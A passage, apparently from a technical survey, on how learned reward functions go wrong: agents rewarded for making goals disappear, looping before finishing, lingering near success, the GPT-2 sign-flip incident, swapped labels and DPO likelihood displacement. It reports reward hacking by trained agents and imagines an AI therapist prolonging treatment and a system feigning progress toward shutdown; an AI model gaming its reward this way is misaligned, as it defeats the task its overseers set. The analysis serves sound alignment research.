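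Neither cutting videos short nor changing their instructions is sure to supply the missing case, in which the object has disappeared but the task is unfinished. A shortened video usually stops before the object disappears, so it adds another example of a visible object and an unfinished task, which the data already had plenty of. Changing the instruction can work better. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a robot puts a pepper in a pot, and the new instruction is to put it on a shelf. If the pot hides the pepper, the video becomes an example of the missing case.

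In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) adapted the reward model Robometer with failures from four sources: an operator guiding the robot arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people failing at the task, and simulation. They then used the original and adapted versions to train real robots to lift a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups. Robots trained with the original Robometer succeeded in 40 per cent of trials on average, while the averages for the adapted versions ranged from 60 to 73.3 per cent.

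In the cup-stacking task, the failures corrected an error in the original reward model, which gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some of the cups were already stacked. Training the robot on that original reward cut its success rate from 45 to 5 per cent. More failures did not always help. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved the reward model, but 20 made it worse than no adaptation, possibly because the researchers also trained for longer when they had more data.

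The kind of failure in the training data matters as well as the number. The simulated failures in this study came from seven scripted faults, such as failing to close the gripper, stopping halfway and releasing the object too early. Some of these might let an object roll out of sight, but none was designed to make it disappear.

The missing case is also unlikely to turn up by chance. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* labelled 1,117 videos of robots acting on their own, including their natural mistakes. Most losses of progress came at the end of a failed attempt or after the robot dropped something or failed to let go. The small remainder involved wrong destinations, actions without effect and achievements that were later undone. None of the benchmark's 27 evaluators reliably detected lost progress, including recent general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.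 The general models detected drops far more readily than misplaced objects.

### What a good fit can guarantee

A learned reward can be accurate on its data and still lead an agent to do badly, because the agent's choices can take it to states outside that data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out how much a good fit guarantees. It starts from a base policy π₀, representing the behaviour on which the reward looked right, and assumes that the learned reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that π₀ visits.

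Next, they compare where two policies spend their time. The occupancy measure μ of a policy is the share of its time, discounted for later steps, that it spends in each state taking each action. The distance between a new policy π and the base policy is

χ² = the average of μ_π / μ_π₀ − 1 over what π visits.

It becomes very large if π spends much of its time where π₀ almost never went. With J for the true return and Ĵ for the learned return, both expressed as averages per step, the theorem is

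(J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)) / σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under π₀. The left side is the real improvement. The right side is the apparent improvement minus a charge for leaving familiar ground.

In a small example, each attempt at the green block is a single choice with a single reward. The base policy reaches the block in 50 per cent of attempts, presses the hatch button in 1 per cent and does neither in 49 per cent. The absence rule gives a reward of 1 for reaching the block or pressing the button, and its correlation with the true reward on these attempts is 0.98. A policy that always reaches the block and a policy that always presses the button both receive a learned reward of 1.

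The theorem gives different bounds for the two policies. Always reaching the block gives χ² = 1, which guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.80 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 1. Always pressing the button gives χ² = 99, which allows a loss of up to 1.01 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 1. So a policy can fail the task completely even when the correlation is 0.98.

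If the base policy never presses the button, the data contain no warning about pressing it, the correlation is 1, and the penalty for distance from the base policy vanishes. But the theorem covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does, so it doesn't apply to a policy that presses the button.

One way to recover a guarantee is to keep the agent near the data. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the learned return during training. With the multiple their theorem recommends, always reaching the block scores 0.90 in the example and always pressing the button scores 0.015. Nobody knows r exactly, because it depends on the true reward, so engineers have to try several multiples. The penalty also discourages good strategies that the base policy never used.

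The more common KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone cannot give this kind of guarantee in general. Small differences in action can add up to very different situations. In their simulation of insulin treatment, slightly lower doses eventually took a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The true return, in thousands, was −72.6 for the base policy, −599.0 for an agent trained without a penalty, −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions, and −47.6 with the χ² penalty on states and actions. The same problem arises with a robot that presses a button once and then sits still in an empty room, since one unusual action puts it in an unfamiliar state for the rest of the episode.

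Penalties have a mixed record. Tien and colleagues penalized their agents for leaving the training data, using a second network to estimate the distance. The agents exploited errors in that network and performed even worse. In the wrong-drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues found that the faulty policies were about as far from their starting point, in KL distance, as policies trained on rewards without the fault.

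The other way is to extend the data to situations the agent will reach. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret, which is the loss from maximising an imperfect reward instead of the true one. The bound combines the reward's error on the labelled data with a coverage factor. This factor is large if the optimised policy often reaches situations that are rare in the data, and it can be infinite if the data omit such a situation altogether. The paper proposes labelling examples that cover the situations optimisation might lead to. In the green block example, someone would have to press the button and label the result 0.

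### When the error causes harm

An absence-based reward does harm only if three conditions hold together.

- The data are confounded, and training has settled on a rule that gives weight to disappearance. In the formula above, w is below 1.
- A removal action that the data never showed becomes available to the agent, and it pays more than finishing the task.
- Training, or whatever else selects the agent's behaviour, is strong enough to find that action.

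The second condition failed in the TwoGoals gridworld because the board had no action for removing the goal. If the action had been available earlier and people had recorded and labelled enough uses of it, the data would have contained the missing case. But an expert demonstrator has no reason to press a button that drops the goal through a hatch in the floor, so the data could lack this case even if the button were available throughout the recordings.

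A trial run can miss a behaviour that a stronger search would find. Suppose a robot happens to press the button in one attempt out of 1,000. In a trial of 100 attempts, it has about a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button at least once. Over 5,000 training attempts, the chance is more than 99 per cent, and after the first press the learned reward makes another more likely.

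## Learned rewards that pay the agent for not finishing

An absence-based reward does harm only where the agent can make the goal disappear. Other learned rewards fail even when the goal stays in view. They give the agent positive reward on ordinary steps, and because success ends the episode, the agent can collect more by not finishing. A reward that is negative on ordinary steps has the opposite fault, since the agent can limit its losses by ending the episode quickly, even by failing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to prolong the episode survival bias and the tendency to end it termination bias.

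### Imitation with a classifier

Both biases are easiest to trace in adversarial imitation learning, which learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations while it trains the agent. A neural network called the classifier receives single steps from the demonstrations and from the agent's attempts, and estimates the probability D that each step came from the expert. The agent gets more reward for steps with a higher D. The classifier keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, so the reward changes as the agent learns.

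Engineers usually turn D into a reward with one of two formulas:

r = −log(1 − D), which is never negative

r = log D, which is never positive

Both formulas increase with D, so both give more reward to steps that look more like the expert's, but they have different effects on when an episode ends. The agent normally receives nothing after the end of an episode, which amounts to a reward of 0 on every later step. The positive formula never gives less than 0, so it favours staying in the episode, while the negative formula never gives more than 0, so it favours ending the episode by any available means.

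Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured the effect of the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, so every step earned the same positive reward regardless of the demonstrations. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A constant positive reward works in Hopper because staying upright is much of the task, but in a task that ends when the agent succeeds, it rewards the agent for not finishing.

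### One loop before the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem in an example with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The only other possible move leads from the middle back to the start. Suppose the agent goes back once before it reaches the goal, and the classifier trains to convergence on these two paths. For each move, the classifier then outputs the move's share of the expert's steps, divided by the sum of that share and the move's share of the agent's steps.

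| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of agent's steps | D | Reward, −log₁₀(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.477 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier has made no mistake. The move to the goal earns the most, and the move back earns the least that the formula allows. But with γ = 0.99 the returns are

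expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

one loop: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The move back has no penalty and lets the agent collect the 0.301 again. The expert's path would have the higher return only if the reward for moving from start to middle were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the final move, and here it is 63 per cent. The logarithms are to base 10, and natural logarithms would multiply both returns by 2.3.

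With these rewards and no time limit, an agent that loops forever earns about 15.1, more than any agent that reaches the goal, so the reward is reversed. If there is a time limit, the best policy is to loop until the last moment and then finish, like the robot that delayed driving onto the green block when it received an extra 0.1 for every step.

Retraining the classifier may not raise the reward for finishing enough to solve the problem. Once the agent stops finishing, only the expert makes the final move, so the retrained classifier gives that move a higher reward. In this example, the reward would have to reach about 15 to outweigh endless looping. That requires a classifier whose D is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and Jena and colleagues note that implementations usually cap the reward to keep training stable.

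Jena and colleagues also analyze a more general case, in which a perfect classifier gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive the reward once, or alternate between wrong and right actions and receive it every second step. Alternating yields at least as much total discounted reward whenever the discount factor γ is 0.618 or higher, and in practice engineers set γ close to 1.

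### A reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They include this state in both the expert's recordings and the agent's. The classifier then learns a reward for it, as for any other state, which replaces the assumption that the time after an episode is worth 0. If experts always finish, the ended state looks like the expert's behaviour, so its reward is high.

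In the three-state example, suppose the ended state gives a reward of 0.301 per step and the other rewards stay the same. The expert's return becomes about 30.3 and the looping agent's about 30.0, because the loop delays the rewards that follow success. Looping forever still has a return of only 15.1.

The researchers tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. People gave 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset and a hand controller. With the positive formula alone, the agent failed completely to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. With the full method, which includes the learned reward for the ended state, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

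The repair is weaker when an episode can end in more than one way. Jena and colleagues tested it in five gridworld tasks, two of which end only in success. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. The other three tasks can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one was opened first. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives the share of successes in 60 recorded attempts, 20 from each of three training runs.

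| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive formula | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative formula | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative formula, D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ended state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Because of survival bias, agents trained with the positive formula kept their episodes going until the time limit in every task. Termination bias did less damage, because a trained classifier still gave the wrong door a lower reward than the right one. With D fixed at 0.5, the agent had no information about the task and only a reason to end the episode, yet it solved Empty every time.

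The repair's 26 per cent on GoToDoor is about what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random. The ended state has the same description whichever door the agent opened, so it gives the same reward after failure as after success. In the three-state example, that reward came to about 30, compared with 0.477 for the final move, the only step whose reward could depend on which door the agent opened. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different training algorithm, which may explain some of the shortfall.

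The formula in the last row can be positive or negative, and Jena and colleagues recommend it as unbiased. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found almost the opposite ranking on six simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, the positive formula scored at least 0.91 on all six tasks. The formula Jena and colleagues recommend scored close to 0 on three of them. The negative formula did well only on the two tasks where episodes have a fixed length. In the other four, falling over ends the episode.

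Kostrikov and colleagues had already explained why a formula that allows both signs can fail. Early in training, the agent is clumsy and the classifier easily recognises its steps, so most rewards are negative. The agent may then learn to end the episode by falling at once, before it has learned anything else. Each formula does well where its bias suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, exposes this bias with a matched pair of tasks, one where ending early is right and one where it is wrong. One imitation method passed the first and failed the second, so its success was not evidence that it had learned what the expert wanted.

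### The constant that comparisons leave open

Rewards learned from comparisons, without a classifier, can have the same faults. In the usual method, from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compare short clips of equal length. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every step raises both totals in a pair of 25-step clips by 5, so the predicted vote stays the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that when attempts can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

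Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, the quickest route takes 10 steps, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The agent can also end the episode on the first step by failing, for example by driving off a ledge.

| Constant added to each step | Reach the goal at step 10 | Wait for 100 steps | Fail at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.2 | 3 | 20 | 0.2 |
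| −0.2 | −1 | −20 | −0.2 |

All three rows fit the same votes equally well. Reaching the goal at step 10 earns the most only if the constant is between about −0.11 and +0.011, and the comparisons don't show whether it is.

A constant of −0.2 reverses the reward, because failing at once earns more than any policy that reaches the goal. The reward is not reversed at +0.2, since an agent that arrives on exactly the hundredth step earns 21. If there is no time limit and rewards are discounted at γ = 0.99, never arriving becomes the best policy once the constant exceeds about 0.0101.

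### How practitioners fix the constant

One remedy is to give every episode the same length, which makes the constant harmless. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* did this for a different reason. Ending an episode when a robot falls gives the agent information about the task, and the researchers wanted such information to come only from human votes. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the end of the game from the agent, which turned play into one continuous episode.

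Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the same method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and their Seaquest agent never learned to surface, although the player's submarine must do so regularly for air. The simulated votes included a small penalty for the end of a game, but the extra shooting time the agent gained by staying under water was worth more. Its average score was about 500, whereas the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score averaged 12,400. The comparison is uneven, because the second agent received a score on every step, while the votes covered less than 1 per cent of the first agent's experience. The votes also did not reflect how much more the game rewards rescuing divers than shooting.

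Ibarz and colleagues also shifted the learned reward so that its average over the labelled clips was 0. This fixes the constant, but its value depends on which clips people happened to label and may not be a good one. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success, and one labelled step in 100 is a success. Centring subtracts 0.01 from every step, which does little harm in the example above. But if one labelled step in five is a collision worth −1 and the rest are worth 0, centring adds 0.2 to every step, so the agent gets 0.2 for each step it waits without colliding. This mattered less in the Atari experiments because the agents played one continuous episode.

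Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, use the comparisons to determine the constant. They extend clips past the end of an episode with extra steps whose reward is fixed at 0. Suppose one 25-step clip reaches the goal at step 10, followed by 15 of these extra steps, while another wanders for all 25. If reaching the goal earns 1 and the constant is 0.2, their totals are 3 and 5, and the voting formula (with β = 1) gives the successful clip only a 12 per cent chance of being preferred. With a constant of 0, the chance is 73 per cent. If people usually prefer success, the smaller constant therefore fits their votes better. Unlike Kostrikov and colleagues' repair, this one fixes the reward after the end at 0 and adjusts the other rewards relative to it.

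### When a step towards the goal counts as the goal

The votes can mislead as well as the constant, because people may judge a clip by where the agent ends up. Knox and colleagues (2022) give an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps. Both total −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The agent heads towards its goal in one clip and away from it in the other, and most people would presumably prefer the first. They also collected real votes in a gridworld, and a model based on how far each clip fell short of the best possible play predicted those votes better than the usual formula did.

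*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes how bad the results of this can be. It distinguishes a state's reward from its value, which is the reward a good agent can expect from there onwards. A doorstep may have no reward but a high value. If a learned reward includes that value as reward, the agent gets rewarded for standing on the doorstep.

Their example also has three states, but the agent now acts for ever and its aim is the highest average reward per step. An ordinary state pays 0, a stepping stone pays −1 and the goal pays a large amount M. From the ordinary state, the agent reaches the stepping stone with only a small probability ε per step. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the ordinary state. The best policy always moves on, with an average true reward of

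ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

The worst policy stays on the stepping stone for ever and averages −1.

The researchers define confusion as a mixture. Up to rescaling and a constant shift, the learned reward is

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is now the degree of confusion. Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Measured from the ordinary state, the stepping stone has a value of about 97, because the goal is one step away. Mixing in just 3 per cent of the value raises the stepping stone's reward from −1 to about 1.9.

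| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | 1.9 | −1 |

With these numbers, a degree of confusion above about 2 per cent reverses the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however slight, the policy that maximises the learned reward is the worst possible one once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

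They also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce the confusion. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state, and vote according to the reward so far plus the value of the state where each move ends. With unlimited data that connect all the states, the usual method then learns the value plus a constant as the reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that reward stays on the stepping stone forever, and with ε = 0.01 this happens for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

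Knox and colleagues (2023) reach a milder conclusion because they assume a different way of voting. If people vote by how much each action loses compared with the best one, the usual method learns an approximation of the optimal advantage:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The advantage is the true reward with potential shaping, using the value as the potential, so the best policy is unchanged. Because the advantage subtracts the current state's value, an agent that stands still just short of the goal gains and loses the same value on every step, whereas under Marklund and colleagues' voting model it collects that value each time. A learned advantage can still go wrong, since small errors may give some loop a positive total reward, which the agent can collect forever by repeating the loop.

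The proofs about severe failure apply only to the three-state example and assume that people know the true value of every state. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can seldom return to the goal but can easily linger at a promising state with a poor true reward. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the system receives learned reward for each short success and a cured patient leaves, it gets the most reward by repeating the short exercises and never curing anyone. They also imagine a system whose users want it to shut down. If it receives learned reward for steps towards shutdown, it gets the most by continuing to take such steps while staying on.

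### The agents on the ladder and under the window

For evidence from trained agents, Marklund and colleagues rely mainly on the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed.

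Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch for 50 million steps. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents scored far below those whose reward model had kept learning from new labels. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to loopholes in the reward and refer readers to videos, but there is no mention of a ladder or a window in their text. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state in the conference version of their paper that they based their account of the ladder on one of these videos, which shows a high predicted reward as the agent climbs. They class the Private Eye behaviour as a separate phenomenon, in which the agent is rewarded for nearly catching the suspect.

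The original setup fits their explanation of the ladder less well than it appears to in the video. They argue that people's votes reflect expected future reward, but the labels were almost certainly simulated, because the frozen models came from the best of several runs and the human-labelled experiments had only one run per game. The simulated votes depended on the points scored within a clip, not on the reward expected after it.

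Ibarz and colleagues point to timing instead. They note that agents can exploit imprecisely timed rewards in some games, and refer to these failures. Each clip lasted 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and a vote applied to the whole clip rather than to the steps that earned the points. If the agent is usually on the ladder shortly before it scores, a reward for being on the ladder fits many of the votes. In some experiments, they also automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's, which could have added reward to any place the expert passed through. Either process can produce a reward for being near success, even if nobody mistook the means for the end.

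Success did not end the agent's rewards either, because the agents played one continuous episode. The ladder yielded a lot of reward because the agent could stay there, while points were rare.

The experiments with human labels are closer to what Marklund and colleagues describe. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. Under the resulting reward, the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the agents got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a similar result from 2017, in which a Pong agent trained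 on a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of this kind when labelling continued during training. Once an agent began to linger somewhere useless, clips of it came up for labelling, and the new labels lowered the predicted reward there. In some runs, scores still fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong.

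## Learned rewards with the whole sign reversed

Fresh labels can repair a learned reward only if the training program uses that reward with the right sign. In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign during the training of GPT-2, a language model that continues a passage of text. The learned reward seems to have been sound, but the program maximised its negative, so GPT-2 learned to write the kind of text that human raters had marked as worst.

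### The GPT-2 sign error

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue book excerpts by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labellers saw four continuations of an excerpt and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write text with a higher predicted reward. When the reward had the correct sign, labellers preferred the text of a model trained with 5,000 such choices to the original model's text 88 per cent of the time.

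A reward for happy text does not keep the text readable. In a test that used an automatic sentiment score and no other restraint, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, and the quantity to maximise became

R = r − λ log(π / ρ)

where r is the learned reward for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training fully succeeds, the model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/λ). Text that the original model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is enormous.

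According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward. On its own, that mistake would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug reversed the KL penalty as well. The account makes sense only if the first flip reversed the whole of R:

−R = −r + λ log(π / ρ)

The penalty has become a bonus for text that the original model would not write, so the best policy is gibberish. The second flip turned the bonus back into a penalty and left

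−r − λ log(π / ρ)

which favours fluent text with a low learned reward. Had the first flip reversed r alone, the text would have stayed fluent, and the second flip would have made it incoherent. OpenAI has not published the faulty code. A popular retelling, *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, guesses that somebody deleted a single minus sign.

An example with only four possible continuations shows how different the results are. The original model writes a cheerful continuation 30 per cent of the time, an ordinary one 69 per cent and a sexually explicit one 1 per cent, and it gives a string of gibberish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Their learned rewards, in that order, are 1, 0, −3 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The table gives the output of a fully trained model.

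| Quantity to maximise | Cheerful | Ordinary | Explicit | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r − λ log(π/ρ), as intended | 76% | 24% | 0.001% | 0% |
| −r + λ log(π/ρ), everything reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| −r − λ log(π/ρ), only the learned reward reversed | 1% | 14% | 85% | 0% |

The real model, GPT-2, produced explicit text because the labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. The reward model had evidently learned to penalise such text heavily. Once the sign was reversed, GPT-2 soon wrote nothing but explicit text, even when it started from an innocent excerpt.

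The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest that letting any labeller halt the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented the problem. This implies that labellers were seeing the output while the run continued. If so, their ratings would have made matters worse, because each low rating for explicit text lowers r for such text, and the reversed program turns that into a higher reward.

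OpenAI published no samples or measurements from the faulty run, so the evidence is the developers' short description of a single accident. It still shows that a trained model can competently pursue a negated reward. The KL penalty, which the researchers had added to keep the text sensible, made this possible.

### Why behaviour alone leaves the sign open

A person's behaviour fits a reward function and its negative equally well, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove with two definitions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An engineer can find a sign error in a program by reading it, but when an algorithm infers a reward from what a person does, there may be no such error to find.

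A planner p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It stands for all of a person's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function R together explain an observed policy π if

p(R) = π

The negative of a planner, written −p, does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If p and R explain the behaviour, then so do −p and −R, because

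(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose a person always steers the robot straight onto the green block. The person may want the robot on the block and pick the best route, or want it to stay off the block and always pick the worst possible route. Both explanations predict the same driving in every room. Under the second, the reward is −1 for arriving and 0 for never arriving, so an agent that maximised it would avoid the block.

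Preferring simpler explanations gives little reason to reject the second explanation, even though it sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Turning one explanation into the other takes only two negations, which add a small number of symbols, c, in any reasonable programming language. Two more negations restore the original, so neither explanation's shortest program can be more than c symbols longer than the other's.

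Engineers already write both programs that maximise a reward and programs that minimise a cost. The two are equally short and may describe the same person. The cost function does damage only when somebody separates it from its planner and gives it to an agent that maximises it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for a stronger claim, that simplicity favours useless explanations of behaviour over sensible ones. One useless explanation combines a reward of 0 everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Both fit the behaviour perfectly and are close to the shortest possible explanations, whereas a sensible account of human biases needs a great deal of detail. They call this claim a conjecture. Their evidence shows that a sensible account is complicated, but a proof would have to show that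 it is more complicated than the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour, and that program might itself contain the sensible planner and reward. The result about signs does not depend on the conjecture.

### The assumption that settles it

A modest assumption excludes the negated reward, namely that people do better at getting what they want than they would by acting at random. Let J be the expected return of the person's policy π, and π₀ a policy that acts at random. The assumption is

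J(π) > J(π₀)

when J counts the person's true reward. Changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of both returns and so reverses the inequality. The negated reward then describes a person who does worse than chance, which the assumption rules out. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods usually assume that people act optimally or with random mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn both the reward and the planner, which is how a person chooses actions given a reward, from data. One of its methods still relies on the demonstrator being close to optimal, and starts from a planner trained on simulated optimal behaviour. Learning the planner gave better results overall than assuming one. But assuming optimal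 behaviour did better in some tests with noise-free demonstrators, perhaps because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best place still reveals where it is.

Assuming that a person does better than chance overall does not determine the sign of every part of the reward. Suppose a person wants to complete ten errands, completes nine and always neglects the tenth out of habit. A random policy completes each errand half the time. If every errand is worth 1, the person earns 9 and the random policy averages 5. If the tenth is worth −1, the person still earns 9 and the random policy averages 4. Both rewards satisfy the assumption, but the wrong one makes the person look more competent, and an agent trained on it would deliberately avoid the tenth errand.

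Even when a person is perfectly rational, their actions can fit both a reward and its negative if an observer doesn't know what they believe. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only one pair of hidden cards would beat her, and there is a 1 in 990 chance that Bob has it. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that she will lose. The two rewards are exact negatives in this hand. An observer could tell them apart by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, provided she acts sensibly on what she knows.

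Comparisons avoid much of this trouble, although the voting formula has the same symmetry. The predicted vote depends on the return G multiplied by the reliability β, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. The question put to the labeller fixes the sign, because a vote records which attempt the person called better, whereas a demonstration records what a person did. This still assumes that labellers understand the question and answer it correctly more often than not.

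That assumption is easy to check with pairs whose answers are already known. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers for GPT-2, mixed such test items into the work and removed people who did badly on them. On the sentiment task, a researcher and a labeller picked the same one of four continuations roughly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. This agreement is poor, but reversed labels would have put it below chance. Agreement among the labellers would not have been enough, because they might all have misread the instructions in the same way.

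### Swapped labels

Comparisons give the wrong sign if the labels are swapped. Let q be the share of votes that an attempt would receive from careful labellers, and suppose a fraction e of all votes, chosen at random, end up in the wrong column. The recorded share is then

q′ = e + (1 − 2e)q

If 70 per cent of careful labellers prefer an attempt that reaches the green block, swapping a fifth of the votes lowers the recorded share to 62 per cent. The learned reward still has the right sign, but the differences between attempts are smaller. With half the votes swapped, the data contain no information about which attempt the labellers preferred. With 60 per cent swapped, the recorded share is 46 per cent and the learned reward is higher for the wrong attempt.

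Random errors therefore have to affect more than half the votes to reverse a reward, but far fewer errors can be enough if they are concentrated in one kind of comparison. Suppose a data set has 10,000 comparisons, and 100 of them compare a robot that reaches the block with one that drops it through the hatch. If labellers see only the final picture of an empty floor, they may get 80 of these wrong. The fitted reward then ranks dropping the block above reaching it, even though only 0.8 per cent of the data is wrong.

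The usual test of a learned reward, its accuracy on held-out comparisons, cannot detect a swap of every label. If a conversion script exchanges the columns for preferred and rejected attempts, it does so in the held-out comparisons too, so the reversed reward is as accurate on them as a correct reward would have been on the original labels. To detect the swap, engineers need at least a few pairs whose labels did not pass through that script. Distance measures between reward functions can also detect the reversal if engineers have a trusted reward.

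Bad labels are harder to catch quickly when labelling and training run at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues found that by the time they identified a worker whose labels were poor, some of those labels might already have gone into the reward model. They often discovered drops in label quality only after a run had finished, and they planned to collect labels in separate batches instead.

### Preference training that raises the opposite answer

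Correct labels do not always prevent the opposite result either. Many developers now train language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dispenses with a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for a fully trained model, in which π is proportional to ρ × exp(r/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r = λ log(π / ρ) + a constant for each prompt

so the language model's own probabilities imply a reward. DPO adjusts those probabilities until the implied reward predicts the votes. For each prompt it raises the gap

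log π(preferred answer) − log π(rejected answer)

The gap can grow while the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. Some other answer must then become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it catastrophic when the probability shifts to a much worse answer.

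The researchers produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first trained the model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, averaged across runs, and notable answers with a different meaning that became more likely.

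| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Opposing answers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
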